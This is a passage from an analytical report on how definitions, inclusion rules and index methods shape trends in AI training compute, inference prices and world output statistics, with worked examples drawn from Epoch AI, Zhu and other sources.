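A single estimate can also change the trend in a short series of record-setting models. Analysts have put the training compute of AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft-playing program, at between 6 × 10²² and 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest estimate relies on a disputed reading of DeepMind's announcement, in which 600 agents each used 16 of Google's chips for 14 days. A later paper described 12 agents using 32 chips each for 44 days. One calculation from those numbers was still about three times too high because of a confusion between single chips and boards that hold several. With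 the highest estimate, growth in 2019 was roughly on the OpenAI trend, but with the lowest, AlphaStar used less compute than AlphaGo Zero had two years earlier.

Subsequent growth was far slower than the OpenAI rate. In Epoch AI's dataset, the first model estimated to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run at that date would have used nearly 10³¹ FLOP, tens of thousands of times as much. The measured rate also depends on the starting point. Taking Grok-3 at 10²⁶ FLOP, the doubling time is 5.4 months from AlexNet and 9.4 months from AlphaGo Zero. Comparing two models is a crude way to measure a trend, but each result is close to one of Sevilla and colleagues' two rates.

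### Reconciling the estimates

In an appendix, Sevilla and colleagues refitted their data over the period Amodei and Hernandez had studied. They found a doubling time of 3.7 months for all models (95% interval 2.8 to 6.2), so the larger sample alone does not explain the disagreement. The table gives their doubling times in months, with the number of models in brackets. The large-scale figures start in September 2015.

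| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (31) | 4.5 (24) | 3.0 (7) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 (62) | 4.2 (47) | 8.7 (15) |
| Whole period | 5.7 (93) | 5.7 (72) | 10.7 (19) |

Sevilla and colleagues offer two interpretations. A single trend may have slowed after 2017, or a group of very expensive projects may have split off from the main trend in late 2015. Under the second interpretation, the OpenAI analysis mixed two trends, and the jump from one to the other looked like fast growth. They favour this interpretation, partly because the single trend failed to predict developments after 2017 and partly because companies had begun to spend far more on a few projects. They say they are not confident in the distinction.

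In every column, growth over the whole period is slower than in either half, which can happen only if the level drops where the halves meet. The fitted line for all models ends the first half at about 10²¹ FLOP and starts the second at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentyfold fall. By the step formula, this lowers the fitted slope by about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which accounts for most of the gap in growth rates. Part of the fall occurs because DeepMind's Go programs raise the end of the first line, but the regular-scale line, which excludes them, still falls about fivefold.

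A change in the sample may explain some of the rest. One way for a system to qualify for the dataset was to have more than 1,000 citations, but papers from 2020 onwards had had little time to collect them, so Sevilla and colleagues selected recent systems by judgement. If this let in more small models than the citation rule had, part of the drop is an artefact and the 5.7-month doubling time is too long. The published fits can't distinguish this effect from chance, since the intervals for both halves are wide.

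The boundary between the two groups is also a matter of judgement. Sevilla and colleagues first picked the large-scale models by eye, then looked for a rule that reproduced the choice. The rule uses a Z-value, which is the distance between a model's log compute and the average for models of about the same date, in standard deviations. They set the threshold at 0.76 and then tested lower ones for 2016–2022:

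| Threshold | Large-scale models | Doubling time, large-scale | Doubling time, regular-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months | 6.7 months |

Moving the threshold adds about a year to the time training compute for large-scale models takes to grow a thousandfold. Splitting the sample at all has a larger effect. Without the split, the doubling time for 2016–2022 is 6.7 months, and thousandfold growth takes about five and a half years instead of nearly nine.

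A pooled series can change slope when researchers move between language and vision, because training compute doubled every 4.8 months for language models and every 6.0 months for vision models. Game-playing systems showed no consistent trend.

### Inclusion rules in a growing database

The dataset behind the 2022 study became Epoch AI's database of AI models, the main source for current estimates. In June 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024, doubling every 5.2 to 6.0 months. Its November 2026 estimate of fivefold a year covers only the five largest language models since 2020. Epoch AI reports that the trend among these models rose by a factor of about 10,000 over that time. The two estimates agree well, but because their periods and samples differ, comparing them cannot show whether growth has sped up.

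Epoch AI has also changed the rules for entering its database. Under the *Epoch Database Guide* (2023–24), a model counted as notable if it had over 1,000 citations, improved on the best result on a recognised benchmark, had historical relevance or was in significant use. *Inclusion* (2026) raises the citation threshold to 5,000 and also admits any model whose training compute cost more than $1 million or 1% of the most expensive run to date, whichever is greater.

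The cost rule selects models by training cost, which is closely related to training compute, the quantity in the trend. Once the most expensive run costs over $100 million, the threshold is 1% of that run's cost and rises with it. Models that qualify only on cost will therefore show growth even if the typical new model is no larger than before. A cheap but influential model from last year may need several years to reach 5,000 citations, whereas an expensive one qualifies at once. The most recent part of the series is therefore skewed towards large models until the smaller ones qualify. Delays in data entry add to this skew, since Epoch AI tries to add prominent releases within days but may take months to add others.

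Definitions of "frontier" also differ between Epoch AI's own pages. Its list of database fields defines a frontier model as one in the top 5 by training compute at its release, while *Data on AI Models* (2025) gives the top 10. The *Changelog* notes that the criterion was "clarified" in May 2025 but does not explain how. If each of the ten largest models used 80% as much compute as the one ranked above it, the geometric mean of the top 5 would be 1.75 times that of the top 10. A series that switched from ten to five halfway through six years would then show growth of about 5.7-fold a year instead of fivefold. If Epoch AI applied one rule to all past models, a single download would not contain this jump, but an analyst could create it by joining two downloads that used different rules.

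A fixed threshold has the opposite effect. Epoch AI keeps a separate list of "large-scale" models, meaning those trained with over 10²³ FLOP. The 2022 study uses the term in an unrelated sense. In the early years only exceptional runs pass such a threshold, but later ordinary ones do too. Suppose that new models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from far below the threshold up to the frontier, and that the frontier grows fivefold a year. The average model on the list is then halfway between the threshold and the frontier on that scale, so it rises half as fast, by a factor of 2.2 a year. The list is useful for counting models above a legal or practical limit but gives a misleading growth rate.

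### GPT-5 and the growth of post-training

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text from a very large collection, then post-train it to refine its behaviour. Until about 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A series that counted only pre-training missed about 1% of total training compute.

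New reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for solving problems, changed the ratio of pre-training to post-training compute from September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training instead spends $20 million and $2 million, which cuts total training compute by a factor of about nine with no loss of performance.

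This is probably why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI calls the exact numbers uncertain but considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. The fall is a real change in how OpenAI trained its models, so forecasters should not correct for it. But it weakens the link between training compute and capability that many forecasts depend on.

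Two series that can both be called "frontier training compute" used to move together but have diverged. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 had, according to Epoch AI, which implies growth of at most 1.6-fold a year. Over the same period, compute for the most compute-intensive models grew fivefold a year, or about 56-fold in total. This second series includes models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, that did not clearly outperform smaller rivals.

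Epoch AI's comparison counts only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since its estimated spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final runs or serving users. A final-run series can therefore fall while a developer's total research compute rises.

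### What counts as training

A hypothetical pair of models shows how much the definition of training compute can change a series. A developer pre-trains model A with 30 × 10²⁴ FLOP and post-trains it with another 1 × 10²⁴. The developer then uses A to generate part of the training text (synthetic data) for a smaller successor, model B. Training a small model on a larger one's output is a form of distillation. Figures below are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

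| What the series counts | Model A | Model B | B as a multiple of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 30 | 6 | 0.20 |
| Plus post-training | 31 | 9 | 0.29 |
| Plus generating synthetic data | 31 | 13 | 0.42 |
| Plus training the model that wrote the data | 31 | 44 | 1.42 |

Compute falls from one model to the next under the first three definitions and rises under the fourth. The fourth best measures the compute a newcomer without model A would need. But it counts A's training twice, so adding up such figures would overstate the industry total. Epoch AI treats whether to include the larger model as an open question.

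Reinforcement learning compute is easy to undercount even when the definition includes it. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens covers the tokens a model learns from. During reinforcement learning, the model also generates attempts, and each generated token takes about 2 × parameters operations for the forward pass. Suppose a developer generates ten attempts of equal length and trains on one. For each training token, generation then takes about 20 × parameters operations and training takes 6 × parameters, so the formula captures less than a quarter of the total.

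Legal definitions tend to be broad. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act's recitals include pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in that total. On this reading, model B's total is 13 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the threshold, although its pre-training and post-training together are below it. If developers began to report totals under this definition, a series that had recorded only training runs would jump for any model that relied heavily on synthetic data, even if developers had not changed how they train.

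Epoch AI's documentation is less consistent on this point. Its *Records* page defines training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning, but its *Estimation* page says that fine-tuning compute goes in a separate column. Only 260 of the 3,731 models have an entry in that column. The difference hardly mattered when fine-tuning was 1% of the total, but post-training is a third of model B's total.

### When developers stop disclosing

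Epoch AI's database has a training-compute figure for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, or 38%. Missing values do not bias a trend if they are missing at random, but they do if the developers who stop publishing compute data differ from those who continue.

Suppose the largest runs of secretive developers always use five times as much compute as the largest runs of open ones, and both grow fivefold a year. Halfway through a six-year series, the secretive developers stop disclosing. The largest known run then drops to a fifth of where it would have been, a step of −0.70 orders of magnitude. The fitted growth rate falls from 5-fold to 3.3-fold a year, or to 2.2-fold in a three-year window centred on the change, so an analyst would see a slowdown even though actual growth had not changed.

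Sevilla and colleagues listed undisclosed models among the possible reasons why large-scale compute had grown more slowly since 2016. The slowdown would be real if it came from the other causes they listed, which were a chip shortage, the difficulty of building large computing clusters and limits on budgets. Their data could not distinguish between these explanations. Small models can also be missing from the record because, according to Epoch AI, developers are less likely to document models far behind the frontier. If small models disappear from the record faster than large ones, the data will overstate average growth.

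Compilers can fill the gaps with estimates, but these are less accurate than disclosed figures. Epoch AI based its GPT-4 estimate on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training, and labels the result "speculative". In its work on OpenAI's compute spending, Epoch AI allowed for one training run lasting anywhere from 90 to 165 days. The upper figure is 1.8 times the lower, and uncertainty about the chips adds to the uncertainty in compute. As disclosure declines, more of the latest values in a series are estimates of this kind, and the latest values most affect a forecast's starting level.

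When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. This assumes that the new model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve, so Epoch AI recommends using models of similar efficiency. If the developer has found a more efficient method, the estimate will be too high. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, so a curve fitted to older models would probably have put its training compute above GPT-4.5's, whereas Epoch AI concluded that it was lower. Epoch AI advises analysts to leave such estimates out of any study of how performance depends on compute, and its database marks them so that users can filter them out.

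## The price of AI inference

Developers often keep training compute secret but publish the price of using their models. Most sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software call the model, and charge per million tokens. Buyers care about text read, questions answered or work finished, and the number of tokens these take varies between models and over time. Published estimates of how fast inference is getting cheaper range from 7% to 900-fold a year, largely because the methods hold different things constant.

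### What a posted price leaves open

Sellers usually charge one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher one for output tokens, which it writes. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* gives prices of $2.50 and $15 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, launched in March 2026, and $0.20 and $1.20 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna after a price cut in July. To get a single price for each model, an analyst has to assume a ratio of input to output tokens, known as the blend.

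| Blend (input to output) | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | $8.75 | $0.70 | 12.5 |
| 3:1 | $5.63 | $0.45 | 12.5 |
| 10:1 | $3.64 | $0.29 | 12.5 |

The ratio is the same in every row because output costs six times as much as input for both models. If that multiple had changed, the choice of blend would affect the trend too. An analyst who switched from a 1:1 to a 10:1 blend halfway through a series would add a false 58% price drop.

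Many customers pay less than the posted price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) lists cheaper rates for work that can wait, discounts for committed use, private agreements with large firms, and prompt caching, which lowers the charge for input that the seller has already processed. If 80% of a customer's input to GPT-5.4 comes from a cache at a tenth of the normal price, the customer pays $4.28 per million tokens at a 3:1 blend instead of $5.63. If caching spreads while posted prices stay the same, buyers' costs fall by up to 24% with no change in a list-price index. The first version of the paper, dated 1 September 2026, argued that discounts had grown and that true prices must therefore have fallen faster than posted ones. The November revision drops this claim because public records don't show whether discounts grew or shrank.

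Tokens themselves are not a fixed unit. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and different tokenizers split the same text differently. BOND uses OpenAI's rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 words, so a million words take about 1.33 million tokens and cost $7.50 at GPT-5.4's blended price. The price per word is

price per word = price per token × tokens per word.

If a hypothetical new tokenizer made 15% more tokens from the same text, the cost of a million words would rise 15% to $8.63 at an unchanged token price. If the token price were cut by 10% at the same time, a series of token prices would show the cut, but the buyer would pay 3.5% more per word than before.

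An analyst can correct for a difference between two tokenizers by running both on the same text and using the ratio of the token counts as a link factor. The text should resemble what buyers send, since the ratio can differ between languages and between prose and code. An error of 15% matters little when prices have fallen fast for a decade, but it can easily reverse the sign of a price change over a few months.

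The number of tokens a model uses per task varies widely. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and buyers pay for those steps. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models and tracks their prices, reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 per task on its test suite at the highest reasoning setting. That was about a third of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored one point higher. Terra and Luna, two models in the same family as Sol, cost about 50% and 80% less per task than Sol and scored 4 and 8 points lower.

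The cost of using a single model also depends on its reasoning setting, even though the posted price per token stays the same. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that for every setting of Terra, some setting of Sol or Luna scored higher at the same cost, or at least as high at a lower cost. A buyer who cared only about this test would never have chosen Terra, yet an index that weights all listed models equally counts Terra's price as much as Luna's.

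### The cheapest model above a fixed score

The simplest way to account for improvements in models is to choose a benchmark score and track the lowest price of any model that reaches it. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites an example from Stanford's AI Index. The price of matching the performance of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year.

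Cottier, Snodin and colleagues applied this method to several benchmarks and scores in a 2025 Epoch AI analysis, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. The price declines ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The next table shows one series from the analysis, the successive lowest prices for a score of at least 87% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

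| Model | Release | Price per million tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 87 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | $6.00 | 88 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | $3.50 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | $0.18 | 88 |

A least-squares line through the logarithms of the first four prices falls 6-fold a year, and including the fifth price increases the rate to 35-fold. The required score affects the rate just as much. Only two of these models scored 88, and the price fell 33-fold from the first to the second in under eight months, or about 260-fold a year. Rates in the hundreds can therefore come from a few models released close together, and they are a poor basis for projecting prices over several years.

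Two features of the method raise the measured rate of price decline. A series of record lows never rises, so it keeps a temporary bargain price even after the seller withdraws it. Benchmark scores also depend partly on luck, so a cheap model can set a new low for a capability it may not quite have. On the other hand, the method ignores quality above the threshold, which can lower the measured rate.

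### Paying for all the tokens

A token price can fall while the cost of an answer rises. If a new model matches an old one's score at a twentieth of the token price but uses four times as many tokens, the cost of the answers falls 5-fold, not 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied prices by the number of tokens each model used on a whole benchmark. For prices between April 2024 and November 2025, they fitted the regression

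ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ ln[s/(1 − s)] + β₂t + error,

where s is the model's score, as a proportion between 0 and 1, and t is time in years. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in log cost a year at a given score. The expression in square brackets stretches the ends of the scale, so that moving from 90% to 95% counts for more than moving from 50% to 55%.

The main sample excluded any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, so the 5- to 10-fold annual decline applies only to the best-value models. Including all models cut the measured progress almost in half. There were 93 models for GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, but only 19 for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering.

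Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimated rates of price decline are lower than Epoch AI's. They counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data started a year later, after what may have been an unusually fast early phase. Their rates also vary widely with the level of performance. The cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models and 1.7-fold a year among the lowest-scoring group.

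Inference prices fall partly because chips get cheaper, so a forecast that multiplies the fall in inference prices by the growth in chip performance per dollar counts the hardware gains twice. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes by looking at open-weight models. Any company can host these models, so their prices should be close to the cost of running them. The researchers divided the fall in these prices by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining decline, about 3-fold per year, to better algorithms. This result assumes that hosts' profit margins stayed small throughout.

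Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI also counted all the tokens in *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026). They estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, and Epoch AI put the annual fall at 13-fold in an article of 28 September 2026. For each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and game puzzles, Emberson and Roodman took the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

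In one example, OpenAI's o3 answered GPQA Diamond questions at an average cost of $0.30 each, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched its score for $0.0004 per question. That 725-fold drop is equivalent to at least 80-fold a year, much faster than the average decline. The score was 81.25% of answers correct, which Emberson and Roodman count as 75% because they rescale scores to remove the benefit of guessing.

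The price of a given capability also falls more slowly over time. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that costs fell by an average of 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when models first reached a capability level and by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing the idea, that the first seller to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

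Because of this slowdown, projecting the average rate can overstate future price declines. A capability that is already two years old would become about 170 times cheaper over the next two years if its price fell 13-fold a year, but only 22 times cheaper if it fell 32% a quarter.

### The comparison with earlier technologies

Epoch AI's article is titled *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. The table lists the annual declines that Pplware quotes from the report and adds how long each technology would take to become 100 times cheaper at that rate.

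| Technology | Period | Price fall a year | Years to become 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| US household electricity | 1892–1973 | 1.05-fold | 94 |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16-fold | 31 |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51-fold | 11 |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84-fold | 7.6 |
| AI at a given benchmark score | Since 2023 | 13-fold | 1.8 |

On a logarithmic scale, the price of AI inference has fallen about four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as that of computing. But the AI series covers only about three years, while the others cover between 24 and 81 years. An average over a long period includes slow stretches as well as fast ones, and nobody yet knows whether AI prices will have slow stretches. A fairer comparison would be between AI and the fastest three years of each earlier technology.

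Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that the series measure different things. A kilowatt-hour was much the same product in 1973 as in 1892, and its price is what households paid. The AI figure is the lowest cost of reaching a given test score, which a buyer would pay only by always switching to the cheapest model. Developers may also train models specifically to do well on popular tests, which would lower the cost of a score more than it lowers the cost of useful work.

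Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes a price fall by a factor of hundreds of thousands within five years, but notes that the values before 2023 in the report's AI line are extrapolated from the later trend and outside research. A 13-fold annual fall compounds to about 370,000-fold over five years, but only about 2,200-fold over three.

AI would probably still top the table under a stricter comparison of this type. Even the slower price decline for two-year-old capabilities, 4.7-fold a year, is 2.5 times as fast as the decline for DNA sequencing on a logarithmic scale. But AI's lead depends on measuring the cheapest model at each score, and it disappears when the index covers everything on sale.

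### Zhu's index of posted prices

Zhu built an index of that broader kind, using the hedonic method that economists apply to computer chips. The price data came mostly from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, which Gundlach and colleagues also used. The data contain 21,024 observations of 3,208 models from 86 providers between February 2024 and August 2026. Far fewer models had benchmark scores, so the main results are based on 496 models.

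No single benchmark covers every model, so Zhu measured quality by combining 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability scale with the equation

ln[s/(1 − s)] = a(θ − d) + error,

where s is a model's score on a benchmark, θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Zhu fixed the scale by setting a to 1 and d to 0 for GPQA Diamond. A model with a capability of 0 should therefore score about 50% on that test, one with a capability of 1 about 73%, and one with a capability of 2 about 88%.

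Old benchmarks become too easy and new ones replace them, so the scale needs tests that span both periods. Zhu used ten such tests as anchors. Each had at least ten scores on either side of July 2024 and could still distinguish between recent models. The method first estimates a and d for the anchors alone, then holds those values fixed while placing all other benchmarks and models on the scale, so any defect in the anchors affects the whole scale.

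The price regression has the same form as the one for chips, with θ in place of log performance and a separate δ for each month. Zhu ran it on 13 months of data at a time, kept only the change in δ between the last two months, then moved the window forward a month and repeated. Chaining these monthly changes gives the index. The moving window lets β, the premium buyers pay for capability, change over time. A model one standard deviation more capable than another sold for 3.5 times as much in the first window and 1.9 times as much in the last.

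From January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu's main hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year in natural logarithms (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40%, while a matched-model index of the same market fell by 0.07 a year, or about 7%. As in the chip regressions, the change in the hedonic index equals the change in average log price minus β times the change in average capability. The entire decline came from the capability term. Zhu's figures imply that the average log price of the models on sale rose slightly, by about 0.07 a year, while the models became much better, which a matched-model index doesn't capture.

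Two of the 18 monthly changes account for half of the decline, and the index did not fall over the last seven months. Starting one month later, in February 2025, lowers the rate of decline from 0.51 to 0.43. With 7-month windows, the rate is 0.31 and its interval includes zero. With 25-month windows, the index rises by 0.06 a year, but that version has results only for January to July 2026, when the main index had also stopped falling. Zhu concludes that the rate describes these 18 months and does not support a forecast.

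### Same ranking, different trend

Benchmark questions can leak into training data, which raises scores without raising capability. To look for this, Zhu tested whether models released in different years scored differently on an anchor at the same estimated capability. Six of the nine anchors Zhu could test this way showed such differences. The differences may have other causes, since models from different years differ in more than their exposure to test questions. Comparing models from before and after a benchmark's publication would be a more direct test, but Zhu could not do this for seven of the ten anchors because they are older than nearly all the models.

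Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six suspect anchors. This changed the price trend but hardly affected the ranking of the 496 models (rank correlation 0.998). The table gives the annual fall in price, in log units, with 95% intervals. The two values marked "about" are inferred from the difference and the range Zhu reports.

| Treatment of error in capability | All ten anchors | Without the six | Difference |
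|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (main method) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Regression calibration | About 0.76 | About 0.36 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Point estimates | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

A price regression uses the distances between models, so the trend can change while the ranking stays the same. Suppose two models sell for $1 and $2 in the first year, and two better models replace them at the same prices in the second.

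| | First year, $1 | First year, $2 | Second year, $1 | Second year, $2 | Quality-adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability on scale A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −88% |
| Capability on scale B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | −65% |

Both scales rank the four models identically and show average capability rising by 3. On scale A, the price doubles with each unit of capability, so a gain of 3 corresponds to three doublings and the adjusted price falls to an eighth. On scale B, the price doubles with every two units, so the same gain corresponds to only one and a half doublings.

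Much the same happened in Zhu's data. With point estimates, removing the six anchors barely changed the average capability gain (1.55 standard deviations instead of 1.48), but it cut the typical β from 1.00 to 0.48, so each unit of improvement was worth about half as much. A stable leaderboard order is therefore not evidence that a price index based on it is accurate.

The rows of the first table differ because capability is an estimate, and each row treats its uncertainty differently. Zhu's main method draws 20 random values for each model's capability from the range consistent with its scores, and averages the results. The final interval therefore reflects the uncertainty, but the random variation also weakens the measured link between capability and price, which lowers β. Regression calibration moves uncertain estimates towards the average for models that first appeared in the same month.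 The point-estimate version ignores the uncertainty. Zhu does not know which treatment is correct, so the rate could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.89, before allowing for the width of each interval.

All six central estimates are well above the matched-model rate of 0.07. Under the main method, however, neither the slowdown caused by removing the anchors nor the remaining decline is clearly different from zero. Zhu's own tests identified the suspect anchors, so removing them shows how much the index depends on them but does not confirm that they are faulty.

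### The cost of a completed task

The first version of Zhu's paper reported a quality-adjusted price decline of 0.73 a year up to August 2026. It also said that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. The November version withdraws the claim about tasks and ends a month earlier, since the August prices came from a different source.

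| Version of the per-task index | First month | Change a year in logs, to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One regression for all months | April 2025 | +0.31 (−0.61 to +1.45) |
| 7-month windows | September 2025 | +0.79 (−0.16 to +1.75) |
| 13-month windows | March 2026 | −0.48 (−1.45 to +0.62) |

The three estimates disagree in sign and every interval includes zero, so the data do not establish whether the quality-adjusted price per task fell or rose. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured token counts once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied them to all earlier months. About two thirds of the observations therefore combine a price with a token count measured later. If an update had halved a model's token use in early 2026, the index would use the lower count from the start and miss the improvement.

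Zhu's data also can't be used to check Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold decline. Their result depends on the cheapest way to reach each score, and Zhu's per-task prices include only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest way to reach a score between April 2025 and July 2026. The two results are compatible, since the lowest cost of reaching a score can fall quickly even if the average cost across all models does not.

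Cost per task can also change because the tasks change. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the latest frontier models on the benchmarks they studied rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as models grew larger and reasoned for longer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that rising costs per task reflect longer tasks rather than AI becoming more expensive relative to human labour. It estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks the models complete successfully half the time, and that this percentage has not risen. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that harder tasks often take more steps.

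If the typical task grows from one hour of human work to four while its cost rises from $3 to $12, the cost per task quadruples but the cost per hour of work replaced is still $3. A series that does not hold the task constant mixes changes in price with changes in task size, much as a series of average computer prices mixes changes in price with changes in quality.

### Why the rates differ

Zhu also cites an OECD index by André, Bétin and colleagues (2025), which fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 2.4-fold a year. Converted to the same units, the main estimates are:

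| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Price fall a year | Years to become 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model | Each model's own posted price | 2025–2026 | 1.07-fold | 66 |
| Zhu, hedonic | All models, at constant capability | 2025–2026 | 1.7-fold | 9 |
| OECD index | AI model prices | 2023–2025 | 2.4-fold | 5.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Best-value models, all tokens | 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 2.0–2.9 |
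| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest model at each score, all tokens | Since 2023 | 13-fold | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest model at each score, per token | 2023–2025 | 9- to 900-fold | 0.7–2.1 |

The table can't show whether the price decline has slowed, because its series cover different periods. The OECD index ends in January 2025, when Zhu's begins. Joining the two would produce an apparent slowdown from 2.4-fold to 1.7-fold a year, but some or all of that could come from the change of method.

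A larger part of the spread comes from the choice of models. Suppose ten equally capable models sell for $10 per million tokens, and a new one of the same capability appears at $1 while the old prices stay the same.

| Measure | Price change |
|---|---|
| Matched-model index | 0% |
| Average of all listings, equally weighted | −19% |
| Average weighted by use, if half of use moves to the new model | −68% |
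| Cheapest model | −90% |

The averages here are geometric. Zhu's hedonic index resembles the second row because it weights all listings equally, as did the regressions that included Intel's older chips. OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% on 30 July 2026, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). A cut of that size to one of the 295 listings in Zhu's July sample would lower an equally weighted average by about half a percent, however many customers used the model.

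Weighting models by use can change the estimated price decline considerably. Zhu had usage data for only 56 models in 2025. Their hedonic price fell 7-fold a year with equal weights and 22-fold a year when models were weighted by their share of tokens (1.94 and 3.07 in natural logarithms). The equally weighted figure is within the range reported by Gundlach and colleagues and, on a logarithmic scale, nearly four times Zhu's main rate. The choice of models may not explain all of the difference from Zhu's main rate, because the check used a single regression for the whole period instead of moving windows. The sample is also too small to settle the rate for the market.

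The right rate of price decline depends on the forecast. The cheapest-model estimates that count all tokens are the closest match for forecasting when a given capability will become affordable to a buyer willing to switch models, provided the forecast allows for the slower price decline of older capabilities. A forecast of the AI industry's real output needs an index weighted by what customers actually buy, and no public series yet has those weights. If spending on inference doubles in a year, real output grows 2.1-fold with Zhu's matched-model index as the deflator and 3.3-fold with the hedonic index. Using a 13-fold price fall as the deflator gives 26-fold growth, but this assumes every customer moves to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears.

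## Output, adoption and electricity statistics whose coverage changed

Forecasts of AI's economic effects also use broader statistics, such as national output, the share of firms that use AI, and data centre electricity use. Each statistic counts only some activities. Its trend can be misleading if statisticians change which activities they count, or if the definition stays the same but economic activity shifts between what is counted and what isn't.

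### World output since 10,000 BCE

The longest series in AI forecasting is gross world product, the combined output of all countries. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses estimates by the economist Brad DeLong to argue that the growth rate has risen roughly in proportion to the size of the world economy. David Roodman built a formal model of this pattern, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2020. Without its random shocks, the model is

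g = s × y^B,

where g is the growth rate, y is output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. His median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He reads this as a sign that the system is unstable and could explode or collapse. A 2026 version, Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses the same approach to test the view that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

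The series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, in 1990 dollars. That figure is 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimate of a subsistence income. Equitable Growth sets out the indirect reasoning behind the income estimate. A well-fed population can grow by about 2.5% a year, but the world's population grew by only 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345, so most people must have lived close to subsistence. If income per head hardly changed, early output growth is just population growth.

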